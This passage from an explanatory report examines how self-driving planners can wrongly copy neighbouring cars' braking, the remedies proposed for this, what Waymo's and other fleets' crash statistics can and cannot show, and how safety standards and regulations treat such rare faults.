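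CausalVAD only approximates the formula. Tang, Zhou and colleagues first run a trained VAD model on all the training data and group its internal representations into a few typical patterns. CausalVAD then uses the map patterns to estimate which part of each road user's representation is predictable from the surroundings, and subtracts some of that part. The planner still receives information about the map, so it could in principle learn that braking means more at a crosswalk. But the subtraction does not teach it this, and may remove information it needs.

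Compared with a small version of VAD, CausalVAD reduced the average error on nuScenes from 0.74 to 0.54 metres and the collision rate from 0.44% to 0.11%. In turns, which are rare in the data, the error fell from 1.07 to 0.69 metres. In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, CausalVAD succeeded on 19.4% of routes and the small VAD on 14.2%. DriveMoE, a planner optimised for closed-loop driving, succeeded on 48.6%.

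The researchers also tested CausalVAD with false speeds and in new simulated environments. None of these tests isolates their own example, a car that brakes away from a junction, so the better scores could have other causes.

### Planning for an empty road first

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDrive*, divide planning into two steps. For each recorded scene, they calculate the path that the car would take if nobody else were there. The calculation follows the centre of the correct lane and sets the speed from the car's current speed, the speed limit, traffic rules and the curve of the road. A first planner learns to reproduce this path. A second planner, which also receives the surrounding road users, learns the difference between this path and what the human driver did:

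final path = empty-road path + reaction to other road users

The second planner proposes several reactions, and a final component selects the resulting path that it expects to score best.

Wei and colleagues tested the parts separately on NAVSIM. The baseline planner, DiffusionDrive, scored 88.1 out of 100 overall and 94.7 for avoiding imminent collisions. The empty-road planner, which ignores all other road users, scored 78.7 and 70.7, respectively. Adding the second planner raised these scores to 89.9 and 95.7, and adding the final component raised the overall score to 91.2.

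CausalDrive can therefore use a neighbour's braking as a cue at a crosswalk, but it may also copy the neighbour at a red light. The speed calculation for the empty-road path uses only static map information, which presumably excludes the current colour of a signal. In that case, the second planner has to learn to stop for red lights, and the neighbouring car is again an easy cue. If the empty-road path already stopped at red lights, the second planner would usually have nothing to add there and would gain little from copying.

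The NAVSIM score for obeying traffic lights is not enough to settle this, because CausalDrive scored 99.9 and a network that received only ego status scored 99.6. Wei and colleagues describe the NAVSIM results as closed-loop, but the benchmark scores only one plan per scene.

### Learning from the consequences of driving

In reinforcement learning, the model drives in a simulator and receives rewards for progress and penalties for events such as collisions. Training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. A model that follows a nearby car through a red light receives a penalty, even if copying nearby cars would have matched the human driver's actions in 99% of recordings.

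This kind of training can also teach a model to respond differently at a crosswalk than in the middle of a block. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 1,000 points for hitting a pedestrian and 20 points for slowing down, and that slowing down always prevents the collision. When a neighbouring car brakes at the crosswalk, there is a 15% chance of a hidden pedestrian, so the average penalty for driving on is 150 points and the model should slow down. In the middle of a block, the average penalty for driving on is 0.9 points, so the model should continue.

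The result depends on how the simulated drivers behave. If they don't react to pedestrians whom our car can't see, their braking carries no information about hidden pedestrians. The chance of a hidden pedestrian then stays at 1% when the neighbour brakes, and driving on loses only ten points on average. The model therefore learns to ignore the braking, even though the rewards and penalties haven't changed. Likewise, if simulated drivers never run red lights, the model can't learn not to follow drivers who do.

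Trials of reinforcement learning show mixed results even without this problem. In the copycat study by Zhou and colleagues, it helped the planner reach new goals, but the planner had many collisions and often left the road. Wei and colleagues compared DiffusionDrive with and without added reinforcement learning. The version with reinforcement learning scored higher on NAVSIM v1 (91.2 against 88.1) but slightly lower on the NAVSIM v2 scenes where the human driver's path differed most from the empty-road path (72.4 against 73.7). In those scenes, it left the drivable area less often, but one of its comfort scores was 32.6, compared with 79.5 without reinforcement learning.

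Simulators that learn from recorded traffic might contain more realistic drivers. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a simulator based on a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. Xiaomi uses the simulator to test planners and to train them further in closed loop. To check it, the company compared six versions of its planner in simulation and on real vehicles. The rankings matched, with correlations of −0.88 for dangerous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking. The correlations are presumably negative because versions with higher simulator scores had fewer faults on the road.

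This evidence is encouraging but limited. With only six planners, the 95% confidence interval for the second correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.98. A simulator could also rank planners correctly on late braking overall even if its simulated drivers react unrealistically to hidden pedestrians.

### Rules and checkers that overrule the planner

A separate checker, such as Waymo's validation layer, can block a dangerous plan without changing the planner's training. If the system has detected the signal correctly, a rule against entering a junction on red works regardless of which cue led to the plan.

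The audit by Guo and colleagues checks a planner's cues instead of its actions. They point out that CausalVAD and similar methods retrain the planner and infer which cues are spurious from its learned features or from predefined attributes. Their audit works on a planner that is already trained and uses a physical criterion that does not depend on the training data. This makes it useful for an operator who can't retrain the planner, although it may hide a neighbouring car that is braking at a crosswalk.

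Rules about actions can also block a useful cue. Engineers might limit hard braking when the sensors detect nothing ahead, to avoid collisions from behind. At the crosswalk, this rule could stop our car from braking in response to the neighbour's warning. When a police officer waves traffic through a red light, the neighbouring cars are right to go, but a strict rule against entering on red would make our car block the lane unless the rule has an exception.

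Engineers can also write a rule for when the car should use the cue. California's Vehicle Code, for example, forbids drivers to overtake a vehicle that has stopped at a crosswalk to let a pedestrian cross. Engineers could base a rule on this law, requiring a car to slow down whenever a nearby car stops at a marked crosswalk, even if its own sensors detect no pedestrian. Extending the rule to nearby cars that are still braking would give an earlier warning but cause more unnecessary stops. The rule would not cover a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars in the middle of a block.

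### Which remedies can distinguish the crosswalk from the red light

| Remedy | Could it use the neighbour's braking at a crosswalk and ignore the neighbour elsewhere? | Tests of actual driving |
|---|---|---|
| Marked cues (ENP) | Yes, if the first model recognises the context | Closed loop in MountainCar only |
| Random hiding | It does not teach the difference | ChauffeurNet drove a real car |
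| Drivers' gaze (GABRIL) | Possibly, if drivers look at the neighbour only where it matters | Closed loop in CARLA |
| AdaptiveAD | It addresses only the car's own speed | Closed loop in CARLA |
| CausalVAD | Its formula averages over contexts | Closed loop in CARLA |
| CausalDrive | It can use the braking, but nothing trains it to ignore the neighbour elsewhere | None |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, if the simulated drivers behave realistically | Closed loop in simulators; Xiaomi also compared planners on real vehicles |
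| Rules and checkers | Yes, in situations that the rules cover | Waymo's cars use them in service |

The tests on real cars are weak evidence that a remedy works. ChauffeurNet's drive did not isolate the effect of hiding past positions, and Xiaomi's comparison was a test of a simulator rather than a remedy. Waymo's experience is with its whole system, so it does not show how the planner would drive without the checks.

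Researchers could compare the remedies in CARLA with three short scenes. In the first, a neighbouring car brakes at a crosswalk for a pedestrian hidden from the model's car. In the second, the neighbour brakes equally hard to turn left while the model's lane is clear. In the third, the neighbour drives through a red light. A model that always copies its neighbour would pass only the first scene, and a model that ignores its neighbour but reads signals would pass only the other two. Varying the distance, speed and surroundings would make it harder for a model to pass by memorising the scenes.

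## What fleet statistics and safety standards can establish

Crash statistics measure how the whole system performs on real streets, including the car's planner, any separate checks and the remote helpers. They are the best evidence of how safe a fleet is on average, but they don't show which cues a car was using. Most of this evidence is about Waymo, because other US operators publish little or no mileage data.

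### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On its safety data page, Waymo compares their crashes on ordinary streets with the crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes with an injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. The counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

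The reduction in injury crashes depends on the type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

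A car that often followed its neighbours through red lights would probably have many crashes at intersections, so Waymo's low number of intersection crashes is good evidence that its cars rarely do this. Front-to-rear crashes fell the least. A car that brakes because its neighbour is slowing to turn left risks being hit from behind, but so does a car correctly waiting at a light, and the crash counts don't separate the two.

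Three studies give confidence intervals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study co-written by Waymo researchers, examined 11 types of crash and found none in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers. *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) also adjusted the comparison for when and where the cars drove. It appears to be one of two Waymo studies that the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* has accepted, according to a company post republished in *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026).

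The third study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), is independent of Waymo but not yet peer-reviewed. The three researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. Operators have to report even trivial contact, whereas human drivers often don't report minor crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the operators' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

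| Study | Driverless miles | Crashes compared | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Injury, at intersections | 96% | 87–99% |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Airbag, at intersections | 91% | 76–98% |
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million | Any injury | 82% | 77–88% |
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million | Airbag in any vehicle | 86% | 80–93% |
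| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million | Serious or fatal injury | 90% | 78–100% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Police-reportable | 68% | 60–75% |

Insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports, show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers generally. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was with drivers of recent cars, which have better safety equipment. Waymo worked on that study with the insurer Swiss Re.

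### Why the estimates differ

In San Francisco, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in both Waymo's comparison and the IIHS study, but the size of the gap depends on the method. Waymo's page reports 90% fewer, while the rates in the IIHS study imply 76% fewer. The human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's comparison and 1.27 in the IIHS one. Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most, and adds an estimate of unreported crashes. The IIHS study covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and doesn't add that estimate. It also leaves out minor injuries that people probably wouldn't have reported, which lowers Waymo's own rate from 0.67 to 0.31. The two comparisons also cover different periods.

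The average human driver is also a modest standard, since the human crash rate includes crashes by people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This matters especially at night. According to Scanlon and colleagues, human drivers with Waymo's mix of places and times would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. A sober, attentive driver might crash much less often than that benchmark at two in the morning, but nobody has good figures for how many miles such people drive.

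Waymo's cars often travel empty, so fewer people are at risk of injury. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, estimates how much this matters in fairly serious crashes of driverless cars from several operators. Someone was injured in 28.1% of these crashes, compared with 65.6% of comparable crashes of human-driven cars. When Jang counted only automated cars with someone inside, the figure was 43.8%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. These figures measure injuries per crash, not crashes per mile. Waymo replies that its injury counts include people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The similar reduction in airbag crashes supports this reply.

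Another weakness is that the operators write the crash descriptions. Jang had a language model read them to determine which vehicle hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion in only seven of them. Jang therefore used the contact points for the main estimate, which still showed that automated cars were much less likely than human-driven cars to be the striking vehicle in a rear-end crash. Teoh and colleagues relied on the descriptions, but had people read them.

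These comparisons miss some dangerous behaviour. They exclude freeways, so they don't cover Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes. Waymo's page also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police databases don't count untouched vehicles. For example, the comparison omits a collision between two cars behind a Waymo that braked without reason.

Fatal crashes are too rare for a firm conclusion. At the human rate in the IIHS data, one would expect about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so having none in the study period is weak evidence. Waymo acknowledges that it still hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically reliable comparison of fatal crashes.

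### Other operators

Researchers can count other companies' crashes but usually can't calculate crashes per mile, because the United States has no national requirement to report mileage. In the IIHS data for 2021 to 2024, Cruise had 50 crashes that were possibly serious enough to report to the police, 41 of them while driverless. Zoox had ten, including those with a human supervisor. These counts don't show whether either company was safer than Waymo or human drivers.

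The pricing paper mentions a 2024 comparison by Chen and Shladover that included driverless Cruise cars, but only in San Francisco. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, so the comparison does not apply to current fleets.

Jang compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. But a type can make up a small share of crashes because other types are frequent. The driverless data also come almost entirely from Waymo and Cruise, with Waymo accounting for 79%, so they offer little information about other companies.

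### A dangerous fault inside a good average

A fleet can have an excellent crash rate and still handle a rare context badly, as the worked example with two contexts showed for prediction accuracy. Suppose that a car meets a certain context once every 100,000 miles, such as a neighbour braking at a crosswalk for a pedestrian hidden from the car. Suppose also that the car does the wrong thing one time in ten. It then makes one error per million miles:

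(1 / 100,000) × (1 / 10) = 1 / 1,000,000

Over 100 million miles, the fleet encounters the context 1,000 times and makes 100 errors. Most of these errors cause no crash, because the pedestrian stops or the car is far enough away. If one error in 50 injures someone, the fault causes two injury crashes.

At Waymo's reported rate, a fleet would have 67 injury crashes over that distance, compared with 377 for human drivers. If two of the 67 came from this fault, removing it would improve the reduction from about 82% to 83%. Scanlon and colleagues calculated an interval of 77% to 88% for the reduction, so this change would be far too small to detect. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone doesn't affect the crash rate. Waymo's cars kept committing this violation after the recall that was supposed to end it.

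The average can also change when the fleet moves to another city, even if the cars stay the same. In a city where the context occurs once every 1,000 miles, the same software would make 10,000 errors in 100 million miles and cause 200 injury crashes, bringing the total to 265 with the other 65. If human drivers there still had 377, the reduction would fall from 82% to 30%.

### What a run without failures can prove

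Engineers can do better by counting encounters with the rare context instead of miles. Suppose that a car handles all *n* encounters correctly and that each has the same, independent chance *p* of failure. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes the probability 5%:

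(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e<sup>−*np*</sup>. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the solution is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If the fleet in the example had handled all 1,000 encounters correctly, the engineers could be 95% confident that it fails in less than 0.3% of them. A trial of one million miles would include only about ten encounters. If the car handled all ten correctly, the exact upper limit on its failure rate would be 26%, and a car that fails one time in ten would have a 35% chance of completing the trial without a failure. To show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, the engineers would need 3,000 encounters without a failure. That would take about 300 million miles, more than Waymo's entire driverless record to June 2026. A single failure in *n* encounters raises the limit from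 about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

The encounters must also be able to reveal the failure being measured. In the invented recordings of 1,000 approaches to traffic lights, the neighbouring car acted differently from the human driver only ten times. Suppose the neighbour ran a red light all ten times, and the car being tested stopped correctly every time. Only those ten approaches test for copying, so *n* is 10 rather than 1,000, and the limit is again 26%.

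Repeated encounters may not be independent. If the 1,000 crosswalk encounters all took place at 20 crosswalks, and the car's response depends mainly on the street layout, they provide little more information than 20 encounters. The limit is then closer to 15% than to 0.3%.

Software updates reduce the evidence further. Waymo's page combines results from many releases, which Waymo defends as normal in vehicle-safety research and necessary for statistical power. That is reasonable for estimating the service's effect so far, but a new release may have a fault that earlier ones lacked. At two million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in autumn 2025, the fleet would meet the rare context 20 times a week. A release used for six weeks would meet it 120 times, enough to show only that its failure rate there is below 2.5%.

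Simulation can produce thousands of encounters in a day, and closed tracks can produce some with real hardware. The rule of three applies to those simulated or staged encounters. Whether the result holds on the road depends on how closely those encounters resemble real ones, including in why the neighbouring driver brakes.

### Whether total harm should decide

Supporters of deployment can reply that the total number of injuries matters more than one rare fault. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge these cars by consistent data over millions of miles, not by one incident or viral video. Waymo's page cites modelling in which the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers can prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

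The invented numbers support this reply, because keeping the fleet off the road over a fault that causes two injury crashes would mean giving up a reduction of 310. But a company can keep most of its service running while it repairs the fault or avoids the places where it occurs.

A fault in shared software also differs from a human mistake because every car can repeat it. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (2026), an AFP report, cites an International Energy Agency forecast of 700,000 to three million robotaxis by 2035. If a million robotaxis each drove 650 miles a week, about the average for Waymo's fleet in late 2025, the fault would cause 650 errors and about 13 injury crashes every week. At Waymo's current rate, these cars would still have about 440 injury crashes a week, compared with 2,450 for human drivers. The total-harm argument for deployment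 therefore still holds, but one software repair could prevent 650 errors a week, which no single correction to a human driver could do.

The same event can also affect many cars at once, as the San Francisco power failure did, and an update can introduce a new fault across the fleet within weeks. A past average crash rate is a poor guide to either risk. Teoh and colleagues caution that a crash rate below the human one does not make a deployment "safe", and Waymo says on its page that its crash statistics are not meant to establish whether the cars are safe enough. Waymo makes that judgement through its safety case before releasing software.

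### How safety standards treat such a fault

ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of car electronics, covers malfunctions such as a failed sensor or a faulty computer. A planner that follows a nearby car through a red light may have no such malfunction, because the network is behaving as it was trained to.

ISO 21448, from 2022, covers this type of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers who follow it look for insufficiencies, meaning gaps in the specification or limits in what the system can do, and for the triggering conditions that turn them into dangerous behaviour. In the red-light example, the insufficiency is the planner's reliance on the neighbouring car, and the triggering condition is that car running the light. Engineers can then change the planner, add a check or restrict where the car drives, and test it again.

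Under the standard, they should also search for hazardous scenarios they don't yet know about. That is difficult when a model copies nearby cars, since it drives correctly whenever they do. Editing recorded scenes so that a nearby car runs a red light could reveal the insufficiency before anyone on the road triggers it.

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020 that Koopman helped write, requires a safety case, a structured argument that the car is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. A company might claim that its cars don't enter junctions on red and cite tests of signal detection, planning and the final check. An assessor could object that every neighbouring car in those tests obeyed the signal. But the standard gives companies considerable freedom in choosing evidence, so a safety case can appear thorough and still miss this gap if neither the company nor the assessor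 thinks of it.

ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies these ideas to AI in road vehicles. It covers an AI component's whole life, including safety requirements, training data, testing and monitoring in use. For a driving model, this could mean checking that the data includes enough examples of nearby cars running red lights and braking for hidden pedestrians. Adding such cases doesn't guarantee that the model will learn when to use each cue, as the worked example with the two contexts showed.

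The three standards allow evidence about cues, and a careful company could include deletion tests in its safety case. None appears to require such a test or set a limit on how much a plan may depend on a neighbouring car. The standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them.

### What the rules require

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully automated driving systems. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, use credible test methods, and show that the car poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They must also monitor the cars in service and equip them to store safety-relevant data. The evidence that a car is safe comes from simulation, track tests and road trials.

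The regulation is not yet in force everywhere it will apply. WAM reported in June that it would take effect in about a month, but François Guichard, the secretary of the UN working party behind it, told AFP he expected that to happen in January 2027. His date is more reliable because WAM gives no source for its own.

The forum added identical rules to two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for members to recognize each other's approvals. Their votes for the regulation therefore don't by themselves create an approval system in those countries.

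China has also written a mandatory national standard, which was awaiting approval in June 2026 (王, 2026, *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*). It includes standardised test scenarios, which make cars easier to compare. But a company can tune its software to pass them, so they need variations that the company hasn't seen.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to meet standards for data quality, record-keeping, transparency and robustness. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2025) explains that these requirements apply to cars only through separate vehicle legislation. It is also unclear which parts of an automated car count as a "safety component" under the Act, since nearly every part that matters for safety is also essential for driving.

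Under US federal rules, regulators mostly act after a problem appears. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal equipment standards, and NHTSA steps in if it suspects a defect. Companies must report crashes of automated cars, but in June 2025 NHTSA raised the property damage threshold for these reports, bringing it closer to the one for human drivers. The change removes many trivial reports but doesn't reveal errors that don't lead to a crash, which would be nearly all of the 100 in the example.

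None of these rules, as officials and researchers describe them, requires a company to show which cues its model uses. They cover behaviour, safety management and records. A regulator could still test for copying without examining the software, by running each scenario twice and changing only the neighbouring car. If the tested car stops at a red light when the neighbouring car stops, but drives on when it doesn't, the tested car is relying on its neighbour. A second pair of tests at a crosswalk, with and without a neighbouring car braking for a hidden pedestrian, would show whether the tested car still uses that braking as a warning.
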